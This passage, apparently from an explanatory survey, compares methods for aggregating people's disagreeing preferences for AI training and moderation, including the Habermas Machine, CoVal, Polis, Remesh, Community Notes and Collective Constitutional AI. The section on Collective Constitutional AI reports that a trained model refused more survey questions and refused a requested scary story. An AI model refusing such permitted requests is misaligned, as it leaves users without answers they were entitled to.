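In the experiments, however, the choice of function made no measurable difference to a group's average rating or its lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already took both sides into account. The candidate statements may also have been too similar, since the same model wrote them all after reading everyone's opinion. The paper's main results therefore use the average.

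The group was divided on about half of the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, every member at least mildly agreed with a statement from the model. To check whether the statements depended on whose opinions went in or were just agreeable in general, the researchers secretly left some people's opinions out. Those people rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the people who were included, but the two groups' ratings of quality did not differ significantly.

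Agreement of this kind can still leave out a dissenter's main demand. In one published example, two participants thought that speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted lower ones, partly to reduce pollution. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate, asked for stricter enforcement, and added that drivers should learn more about how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution. It included the third participant's concern about pollution but not the demand for lower limits.

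### Do dissenters' critiques change the result?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave participants a chance to object. Their system, the Habermas Machine, predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting method that keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote. The group members then rank several of the statements themselves. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner, and the system produces revised statements for a second vote.

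More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Outside judges found the system better at capturing the majority's perspective, and saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

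The critiques made a difference. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. They might simply have liked whatever came later, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some second-round statements came from a version of the system that was not given the critiques. Groups ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used these numbers to place each one on a line from agreement to disagreement with the proposal, and calculated how much weight the minority's opinions needed to explain the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36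 in the revised ones.

Although the text gave dissenters more than their proportional weight, participants' own ratings shifted toward the majority's side on average. After deliberation, the majority had grown in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority had grown in 20–26%. Dissenters may have been persuaded by better arguments, which is the purpose of deliberation, or they may have given in, a harm that the weight of 0.36 does not capture. Some evidence favors persuasion. People wrote in private, and the share of majority-leaning statements that a group saw did not predict how far it moved. According to a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

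A minority position can also gain support. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

These results do not carry over directly to a shared model. The participants wrote down their views, read a statement about them and could object to it, whereas most chatbot users have no say in how it answers. The essay also warns that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements, and that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in nonstandard English or another language. If the system predicts a dissenter's vote wrongly, the simulated election does not count that person's actual view. According to the essay, however, a designer could adjust the voting method to amplify minority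 voices.

### Keeping the criteria that conflict

OpenAI returned to the disagreements in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released a data set of the criteria that participants in the company's earlier study had used to judge responses. For each prompt, people rated a few ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

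The data set has a full version, which keeps criteria that contradict each other, and a core version, which keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the relevant Islamic context, and the core version contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues state that the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

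The scoring formula for the full version gives dissenting views more weight than a head count would. Each criterion that a response satisfies adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so 16 raters count only twice as much as one. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. The ratings also capture strength of feeling, which ordinary comparisons leave out, although a participant who wants more influence can choose 10 every time.

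Averaging can still hide a conflict within a single criterion. If 70 people rate a criterion 5 and 30 rate it −10, the average is 0.5, so the criterion counts slightly in a response's favor even though 30 people strongly objected to it.

In a test with new responses, the full version's scores put pairs of responses in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, and the core version's did so 76% of the time. These results don't show that the conflicting criteria are dispensable, because the combined ranking averages over the participants, and a loss to a few of them may barely affect it. A better test would compare how well each version predicts the choices of the people whose criteria the core version dropped.

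## How does bridging-based aggregation work?

Bridging-based aggregation scores an option by its support among people who usually disagree. It can therefore select response C (comparing the options) in the running example, which no threshold on total support could do.

Aviv Ovadya popularized the idea in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a 2022 report about how social media platforms choose what people see. Ranking posts by the reactions they attract can favor posts that anger one side about the other, so Ovadya proposed rewarding posts that people on both sides respond to well. He and Luke Thorburn later extended the idea to other systems, including collective decisions. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, trace the practice to YourView, an Australian policy forum that used such a ranking in 2012. They note that the goal is mutual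 understanding and trust, but that most systems measure only approval from groups that one would expect to disagree. Those groups can approve of the same statement without understanding each other any better.

Any bridging-based system has to identify who usually disagrees with whom and combine the support from each side. Polis, Remesh and Community Notes do this in different ways.

### Polis multiplies approval rates

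Polis is an online platform where participants write short comments on an issue and vote on one another's comments. It finds opinion groups from the votes alone, so nobody has to decide in advance which minorities exist. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues describe the steps in *The Structure of Bridging*. Most people vote on only some of the comments, so the software fills in each missing vote with the comment's average vote. It then applies principal component analysis, which places the participants on a flat map that keeps as much of the variation in their votes as possible. People who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It assigns each participant to the nearest of k center points, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

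Writing a(x, g) for the share of group g that agrees with comment x, Polis computes a score called group-aware consensus:

score(x) = product over groups g of a(x, g)

Some groups cast few votes on a comment, so Polis estimates each group's agreement rate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). If three out of four voters in a group agree, the estimate is 67% instead of 75%, and if nobody in the group has voted, it is 50%.

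A comment that one group almost unanimously rejects gets a score near zero, however popular it is with the other groups. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Approval of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five, so a fixed cutoff becomes stricter as the number of groups rises.

### Remesh takes the lowest approval rate

Remesh is a platform for large online dialogues. The organizers usually define the groups beforehand, using what participants report about themselves, and the score is the approval rate in the least supportive group:

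score(x) = minimum over groups g of a(x, g)

Konya and colleagues used this score in dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal turnout but wanted each side to have equal influence, which the formula provides because it does not include group size.

Defining the groups in advance protects a known minority even if its members don't vote alike enough to form a cluster. But it protects only the groups that the organizers thought of. Konya and colleagues also point out that with many groups defined by age, gender and religiosity, a single subgroup can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide. The subgroup's low approval may even be wrong, because Remesh predicts the votes that participants did not cast. Konya and colleagues therefore also accepted statements that did well under a version of the Community Notes method.

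### Community Notes discounts agreement between like-minded people

Community Notes is a feature of the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, describe a scoring method that needs no groups at all. It places every rater and every note on a continuous scale of viewpoints, which it works out from the ratings without being told anybody's politics. A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the prediction for rater u and note n is

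predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i(u) is the rater's leniency. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f(u) and f(n). Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of the scale and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term i(n) is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. In the 2022 settings, the platform showed a note publicly if i(n) was at least 0.40. This threshold replaced an earlier rule that 84% of the ratings had to be "helpful".

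The software finds these numbers by minimizing the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty is 0.15 times the term's square for μ, i(u) and i(n), but only 0.03 times the square for the viewpoints. So when viewpoint and quality could both explain a rating, the fit relies mostly on viewpoint.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and μ + i(u) is 0.5 for all of them. Holding those values fixed and applying the penalties once per rating gives:

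| Ratings of the note | Note term i(n) | Note's viewpoint f(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, in equal numbers, rate it helpful | 0.43 | 0 |
| The +1 side rates it helpful, an equal number on the −1 side do not | 0 | 0.49 |
| Only the +1 side rates it, and everyone finds it helpful | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The first and third notes both have perfect ratings, but only the first passes 0.40. For the third note, the fitted viewpoint value is five times the note term, matching the ratio of the penalties. More praise from the same side would not change this.

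The 2022 version also removed raters whose early ratings had matched its provisional results less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep very low-quality users from influencing the scores, but a careful rater who often rejects what both sides accept would also fail the rater test.

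### Bridging in the pool of 70 and 30

Taking M and N as the two groups gives:

| Response | Approval in M | Approval in N | Polis score (product) | Remesh score (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (care home) | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B (taking the parent in) | 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| C (comparing the options) | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |

C wins clearly under both scores, although A leads it by six points in total approval. Neither score would change if N had three members instead of 30 and the same approval rates. With M at +1 and N at −1 on the viewpoint scale, and the other simplifications above, the Community Notes formula also ranks C first. But C's note term would be only about 0.08, and A's and B's would be near zero, so none of the three would reach 0.40.

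Bridging lets N block M's favorite, A, which a plain count would select. This is a large improvement for N, but bridging also rejects N's own favorite, B. B has the lowest score of the three, even though 95% of N approve of it. If the two groups divided this way on 100 questions, bridging would select the compromise every time, while a proportional share would give N its own answer on 30 of them.

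Even the veto works only if there is an acceptable alternative. If the model had produced only A and B, A would win under both scores, because 10% of N approve of A while 5% of M approve of B. A ranking always puts something first, so N can block A reliably only if the developer also sets a minimum score. The developer then faces the earlier problem of choosing a default for when nothing passes.

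### Which divisions should count?

Blair and colleagues criticize Polis and Remesh for dividing participants into one fixed set of groups. People may divide one way over taxes and another way over religion, and a single set of groups can miss one of these divisions.

Their alternative uses every comment to define a division. For each comment y, they split the participants into those who approve of y and those who do not, and score comment x by its approval on the two sides. They then average these scores over all the other comments:

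score(x) = average over comments y of b(approval of x among approvers of y, approval of x among the rest)

The function b can be the product, the minimum or another rule, and it may take the sizes of the two sides into account. Blair and colleagues prove that every bridging score has this form if it meets three conditions. The score must treat all voters alike, it must stay the same when every voter is duplicated, and the score of two merged sets of comments must be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of comments in each.

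In the running example, suppose that within each group, approving of one response is unrelated to approving of another. Splitting the pool by B then gives 32 approvers, mostly from N, and 68 others, mostly from M. A has 19% approval among B's approvers and 88% among the others, so its minimum is 19%. Splitting the pool by C does not separate M from N, so A has 66% approval on both sides. A's two minimums average 42%, compared with 60% for C and 21% for B, so C still wins.

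A's score is much higher than the 10% it got from Remesh because one of the two splits is unrelated to the dispute. More splits like it would raise A's score further. If fewer than about one split in eight resembled B's and all the others resembled C's, A would overtake C. A minority's veto can therefore weaken when few comments reveal its disagreement with the majority. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on the comments reflecting real divisions, and suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments.

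They also show that the Polis and Remesh scores embody different ideas of balanced support. Suppose 60 people approve of a response, in a population with groups of 70 and 30:

| Approvers in the larger group | Approvers in the smaller group | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The Remesh score is highest when the groups' approval rates are equal, while the Polis score is highest when their numbers of approvers are as equal as possible, which favors the smaller group. In the running example, a new response that all of N and 30 members of M approved of would beat C under the Polis score, even though most of M disapproved of it. So the Polis score can give a minority somewhat more power than a veto, provided that a good part of the majority also approves.

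One of the new scores that Blair and colleagues propose, pairwise disagreement, has a simple interpretation. Take every pair of people who approve of a comment, find the share of comments on which the two vote differently, and add up these shares. A comment scores well if it has many approvers who otherwise disagree. For a single split in which one side makes up a share w of the participants and the approval rates are a₁ and a₂, this comes to

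b = 4 × w × (1 − w) × a₁ × a₂

The factor 4 × w × (1 − w) is 1 for an even split and 0.84 for a 70–30 split, but only 0.19 for a 95–5 split, so divisions between a very small group and everyone else have little influence on the average. The sizes of the two sides do not affect the Polis product in this way.

The choice of method can greatly affect the ranking. In approval votes that 2,836 people cast during the 2007 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou came first under both new scores but 11th out of 12 under the Polis method. Blair and colleagues attribute the Polis result to the particular groups that the clustering produced. They also hid some votes to test how stable each ranking was. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half of the votes were visible, while the new scores held up well. When they imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show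 people, the Polis ranking at the lowest rates of voting was negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data. Real Polis conversations are in this range, since the median conversation in a public collection contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

### A constitution chosen by group-aware consensus

Besides ranking comments or notes, these scores have been used to choose the principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this using group-aware consensus. The project was a collaboration between the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic.

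The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's tools did not cover race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on rules for an AI chatbot and could then add their own. The process began with 21 seed statements and collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that this kind of training could not implement, which left 275 statements.

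Polis found two opinion groups. The median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The researchers wanted the public constitution to contain as many distinct ideas as the one Anthropic was then using for Claude, which had 95, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they reached that number. This target, rather than a principle, set the cutoff at 0.723, well above C's score of 0.36. With two groups, a statement could reach the cutoff with about 85% approval in each, or with 100% in one and 72.3% in the other.

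Some statements that missed the cutoff, such as a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister, had little support in any group. Others divided the groups, including one seed statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution contains neither, but the trained model still has to answer questions where liberty and the common good conflict, so its answers depend on other principles and on what it learned elsewhere.

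The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing responses, which produced 75 principles. About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Two of its principles favor responses that reflect all sides of a situation and that acknowledge more than one correct answer. On the care home question, these two principles would probably favor C.

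Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. People who chatted with both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed on harm by a barely significant 22 rating points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. However, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model did better.

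The public model's principles had support from both groups, but its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe this is because the model declined to answer more often, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality.

The principles changed individual answers too. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it was real, while the other model said it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote the story. One public principle favors the "least scary" response. Few participants objected to that as a general rule, but it disadvantages people who enjoy horror stories. Huang and colleagues recognize that people can agree on a principle and still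 disagree about how to apply it.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of bridging. It compared a model trained on a public constitution with one trained on a company's, and the researchers did not train a third on the statements with the most total support. That third model might have been very similar to the public one, because the participants mostly agreed. On a scale where 0 means that everybody votes the same way and 1 means an even split between agreement and disagreement, the median statement scored 0.25. The votes also covered at most 14% of the possible pairings between participants and the 275 statements, and the Polis method was unreliable at that level in the French data. Mistakes in grouping participants matter less for statements that nearly everyone supports, but they could determine whether divisive statements are selected.

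### Is it still majority rule?

Caputo objects that the collective constitution involves "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose govern the model for everyone, including people who reject them. He points to strong disagreements between the two opinion groups, such as over whether AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities.

This is too simple a description of how the researchers selected the principles. A statement with only a bare majority behind it could not pass a cutoff of 0.723 if the other group opposed it. The statement about marginalized communities is not among the 75 principles, so neither group imposed its view on that question through the constitution.

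The objection is stronger for people who don't form a group of their own. Suppose the clustering puts 60% of participants in one group and 40% in the other, and a religious minority makes up 5% of all participants, all in the smaller group. If this minority unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, approval is 100% in one group and 87.5% in the other. The score is 0.875, and the statement passes easily. In this example, a minority of up to 11% of all participants could unanimously oppose the statement without blocking it. Group-aware consensus protects a minority from the majority only if the clustering makes it a separate group, because approval within each group is still the share of members who accept the statement.

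The objection also concerns users, because a principle with 85% support in both groups still leaves 15% of each group with a model that follows a rule they did not support. Caputo raises the alternative of letting people set the values of the AI they use, which no method of choosing a single constitution can offer.

### Can a bridging score serve directly as the reward?

*Collective Constitutional AI* used the bridging score to select principles, and an AI model then judged responses by those principles. A more direct method would reward each response for its predicted approval across groups. Little published work does this.

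*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes alongside people, while human raters with diverse views continue to decide which notes are helpful enough to show. The raters' feedback would also train the models to write accurate, broadly helpful notes, a process the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper presents this as a design with a research agenda. Birdwatch and its successors, such as Community Notes, already have a steady supply of ratings from people who disagree, which a chatbot developer would have to collect specially.

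*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its feedback comes from citations of scientific papers. A citation count measures a paper's popularity in its field, not whether the people citing it usually disagree with each other.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) develops a related training objective called "consensus". Each response receives a separate reward for each of several qualities, and each group has its own set of acceptable reward combinations. Training moves the model's average rewards toward combinations that all groups accept. As with Remesh, a small group can restrict these combinations as much as a large one. But the method uses only the groups' requirements for the rewards and does not measure how many people in each group approve of a response.

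The tuning formula from the first section roughly shows the effect of a direct bridging reward. Let the reward be the logarithm of the Polis score, with A, B and C equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the tuned model would give C 72% of the time, A 18% and B 10%. With β = 5, it would give C 99.9% of the time. Tuning this hard would make the compromise nearly as dominant as pooled training makes the majority's favorite, and users would almost never get a definite recommendation of either kind.

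The reward's accuracy would also depend heavily on the estimate of the smaller group's approval, for which there is usually less data. If the reward model estimated N's approval of A at 20% instead of 10%, A's score would double, whereas a ten-point error in M's approval would change the score by only about a ninth.

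## Has bridging protected minorities in practice?

Community Notes is the largest public test of bridging. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can rerun the system and see which notes it shows. In most of their studies, the minority is the side of the viewpoint scale with fewer people. Unlike a chatbot, which has to give some answer, Community Notes can keep a note hidden when it lacks enough support.

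### Did bridging improve on a supermajority vote?

To compare bridging with the 84% supermajority rule it replaced, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, others saw it with a note, and a third group saw both and judged how helpful the note was. In the December 2021 round, notes that passed the supermajority rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes that bridging selected made them 41% less likely.

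Bridging also narrowed the partisan gap in how helpful people found the notes. Compared with the baselines, Democrats found the selected notes about three percentage points more helpful and Republicans about ten points more. A gap remained in the April 2022 round, when nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes at least somewhat helpful.

The 41% figure is probably too high. Twitter used the December round to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. In April, with new notes, the reduction in agreement was about 26%. In a later experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets. This is good evidence that the notes work, but the experiment did not compare bridging with another way of choosing them.

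Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied contributors rather than readers. They compared the eight months before bridging replaced the supermajority rule, on February 28, 2022, with the seven months after. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. They also mapped who rated whose notes favorably and measured how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups. On a scale from 0 (the split expected by chance) to 1 (a perfect split), the score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Meanwhile, the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%.

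Contributors disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed camp lines less closely. That should help a persistent minority, since Guinier's defense of majority rule depends on shifting alliances. The change also appeared among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain it. But the study has no control group, so other changes to the platform could have contributed. Independent evaluators rated the later notes more helpful on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

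### Most notes on divisive topics never appear

The veto that bridging gives each side leaves most notes hidden. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024, and only 10% ever appeared in public. The share depends heavily on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give these figures for notes in the public data of June 2026:

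| Topic | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 10.9% |

The researchers assigned topics by searching for keywords, mostly English ones, and could classify only 21% of the notes. Some of the hidden notes were surely bad. But bridging needs at least a few people on each side who can agree, and Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. When no note passes, the post stays up without a correction, which benefits its author.

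Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of published notes later lost that status and disappeared, more often on posts about health or politics. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note was published. Raters whose past ratings resembled the author's became more favorable, while those with opposite histories became less favorable. When the researchers recalculated the scores without the ratings that the second group gave after publication, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. That group had supplied only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around publication.

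Chuai and colleagues see this mainly as partisan or strategic voting, although they acknowledge that their data cannot separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and organized manipulation. The veto could also have been working as intended, because people who had not seen the note earlier now had a chance to object. But a small group can use the veto to block accurate notes as well as misleading ones.

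### Tying contributors' standing to agreement

In September 2022, Community Notes began to score contributors as well as notes. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a contributor's score, called Rating Impact, rises when their rating of a note matches its eventual status of "helpful" or "not helpful", and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their five most recent notes end up "not helpful".

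The rule gives contributors a reason to guess the outcome instead of reporting what they think. To look for signs of such guessing, the researchers reran X's scoring code week by week on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the center.

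They also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after that date. For each rating, they multiplied the rater's viewpoint by the note's, which gives a positive product when the two are on the same side. The correlation between this product and the rating fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so a contributor's side predicted their ratings less well than before. In a similar analysis, minority raters shifted their activity away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, but did not rate less overall.

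A simple model describes how conformity could cause such changes. Each contributor wants to report an honest judgment but also to match the expected outcome, and the best compromise is

reported rating = ρ × honest judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

In the model, the weight ρ on a contributor's own view lies between 0 and 1 and is no higher for more controversial notes. If a contributor thinks a note deserves 0 but expects it to end up at 1, they report 0.2 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.6 when ρ = 0.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, X's method finds each note's true helpfulness once it has enough data. If people conform, at least some scores stay wrong however much data the platform collects.

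Conformity also hides part of the minority. In the model, a contributor's estimated viewpoint is on average

w × true viewpoint + (1 − w) × c

where w is lower when people conform more, and c is a constant on the majority's side of the scale. Let the majority's side be positive, with w = 0.8 and c = 0.5. Someone whose true viewpoint is −0.1 then gets an estimate of 0.02, which puts them in the majority. Moderate members of the minority disappear from the data first.

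### Was it really conformity?

The model shows that conformity could have produced these figures, but several other things changed at about the same time. In October 2022, Twitter made notes visible to all US users, and at the end of that month Elon Musk bought the company. The platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the time of the new rule. Many new contributors joined as well. The software estimates each contributor's viewpoint relative to everyone else's, so newcomers can shift the estimates for people who have not changed their behavior.

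Bertani and colleagues found that the two camps had been growing less distinct since March 2022, six months before the rule, so they may simply have continued to do so afterward.

Alimohammadi and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that contributors who joined before October 2022 moved toward the majority over the next three months, while those who joined during those months hardly moved on average. Raters' viewpoints also suddenly became less clearly divided into two camps on October 1, though the change was small and the test used only nine weeks on either side. The size of the effect depends on the software version. Among the earlier contributors, the minority's share fell by 6.6 percentage points with X's 2022 code but by only 3.0 with a method from its 2025 code.

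The evidence about controversial topics is weaker. The researchers' list of controversial topics includes the rivalry between the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo but not climate change. Their main method of assigning topics agreed with two alternatives on only about 11% of notes. When they instead defined controversy by how the ratings split, they found a similar gap in how often notes became "helpful".

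The rule is also milder than a penalty for disagreeing with the majority. A note generally needs support from both sides to become "helpful", and ratings affect a contributor's score only if the note reaches a final status. A minority rater's score therefore doesn't fall when they vote with their own side on a note that stays undecided.

Both studies found that ratings depended less on viewpoint, but they interpret this in opposite ways. The change could mean that bridging was succeeding because contributors had started judging notes on their merits, or that minority views were disappearing from the ratings because contributors had started hiding their opinions. The ratings would look the same in either case. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some contributors for private ratings that don't affect their standing.

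### Weighting raters by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging contributors by how predictable they are, whether or not they agree with the outcome. The method first fits the usual model. It then measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from the model's predictions, and fits the model again with each rater weighted by

1 / (average squared prediction error)

A rater whose ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one whose ratings typically differ by 0.3. A rater who always rejects notes from the other side can keep full influence, because the model predicts those rejections.

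On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. Better prediction does not show that minorities fared better. The researchers' proof of the method's accuracy assumes honest ratings, and they treat its effect on contributors' incentives as a separate question. The method would also reward contributors who vote for their own camp without reading the notes, because their ratings are very predictable.

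### The same penalty in preference data

A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with their peers creates a similar incentive, and a harsher one if the standard is the majority's answer. Suppose the pool of 70 M members and 30 N members answers ten check questions. The two groups agree on six and disagree on four, including the care home question. Every member of M therefore matches the majority on all ten, and every member of N matches it on six. If the developer removes everyone below 66%, the cutoff in the early version of Community Notes, it removes all 30 members of N. The recorded answers to the care home question change from 70–30 to 70–0, and the reward model's training data no longer shows that anyone preferred taking the parent in.

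Members of N can keep the work by giving the majority's answer on just one of the four disputed questions, which raises their score to 70%. If they all do this, and their switched answers are spread evenly across the four questions, recorded support for N's view on each falls from 30% to 22.5%. The pool would then look more reliable to the developer and show less disagreement.

Paid raters usually can't see one another's choices, so they may find the majority harder to predict than Community Notes contributors do. But they could learn to predict it from feedback on which answers counted as mistakes, and they have income at stake. The early Community Notes filter counted only ratings made before a note received its status, so raters couldn't copy the status, but they could still try to guess it.

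It is unclear how common such checks are in preference data collection. The clearest related case among the data sets discussed earlier is HelpSteer2, which dropped the pairs with the most disagreement. This also removes dissent from the data, but it doesn't teach raters to avoid dissenting. Check questions with verifiable answers, like the repeated questions described earlier, can catch careless raters without penalizing a minority view.

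### A minority that the scale does not show

Community Notes places everyone on a single viewpoint scale. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that a second scale added little, but they had only about 124,000 usable ratings and expected to add scales as the program grew. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on a far larger 2026 dataset. They coded ratings as 0, 0.5 or 1 and measured the typical error on ratings kept out of the fit. The error was 0.377 with no viewpoint scale, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. This is good evidence for two lines of division and very little for a third.

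The first line roughly matches left and right. The researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it. They did not measure trust directly, and part of the second line may reflect region or language. It does seem to capture more than a note's topic. When they estimated raters' positions without any COVID or Ukraine notes, a second line still improved predictions on those topics, by more than the first did. The test could not establish that this second line was the one they interpret as trust.

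X rarely publishes notes that divide people along the second line. Among notes that barely split left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least along the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

The running example shows what can happen to a group that the scale does not capture. The table gives the note term from the Community Notes formula for the three responses, with the same simplifications as before. In the last column, the scale reflects some other division, and M and N are each spread evenly across its two equal sides.

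| Response | Scale separates M from N | Scale reflects another division |
|---|---|---|
| A (care home) | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| B (taking the parent in) | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| C (comparing the options) | 0.08 | 0.09 |

When the scale misses the division between M and N, the ranking is the same as in a plain count of approvals, and A wins. N keeps some protection on Community Notes, because A's score of 0.14 is far below the 0.40 that a note needs. A developer who used these scores as a reward would have no such threshold and would favor A. B does worse than before. In the 2022 settings, a note that scored −0.08 or less counted as "not helpful", so under the September rule people who kept writing notes like B could lose the ability to write notes.

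Adding a second scale might not be enough. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes dividing people along the second scale scored low with either one scale or two, so the current rule would still hide them. The second scale would only show that a particular group supports them. X would then have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is more permissive.

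Weighting raters by consistency could make matters worse for such a group. A model that places raters on a single scale cannot predict ratings that depend on a second division, so raters with firm views on that division would look inconsistent and lose influence.

Small language communities have a more basic problem: they have too few raters. X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, about half as many as usual. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.7%, so the bridging rule itself does not seem to disadvantage these notes. They recommend recruiting more raters in such languages rather than lowering the threshold, which would be easy for a small coordinated group to exploit.

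### A guarantee for every large enough group

Bridging scores each note or comment separately, so the same people can be left out every time. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, add a condition on the whole selection. A platform has n users and highlights k comments, choosing the set with the highest total score that satisfies justified representation, a condition from the theory of committee elections:

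If at least n/k users all approve of some comment, at least one of them must approve of a comment in the selection.

With 300 users and eight highlighted comments, the guarantee means that if any 38 people approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of a highlighted comment. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's demographic group or place people on a viewpoint scale, because the approvals determine the groups.

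The researchers tested this on comments about campus protests from sessions on Remesh with about 300 Americans. For each of ten questions they selected eight comments, using three different scores, and counted the people who approved of none of the eight:

| Score | Left with nothing, without the guarantee | Left with nothing, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, center and right | 15% | 4% |
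| Automatic rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% |

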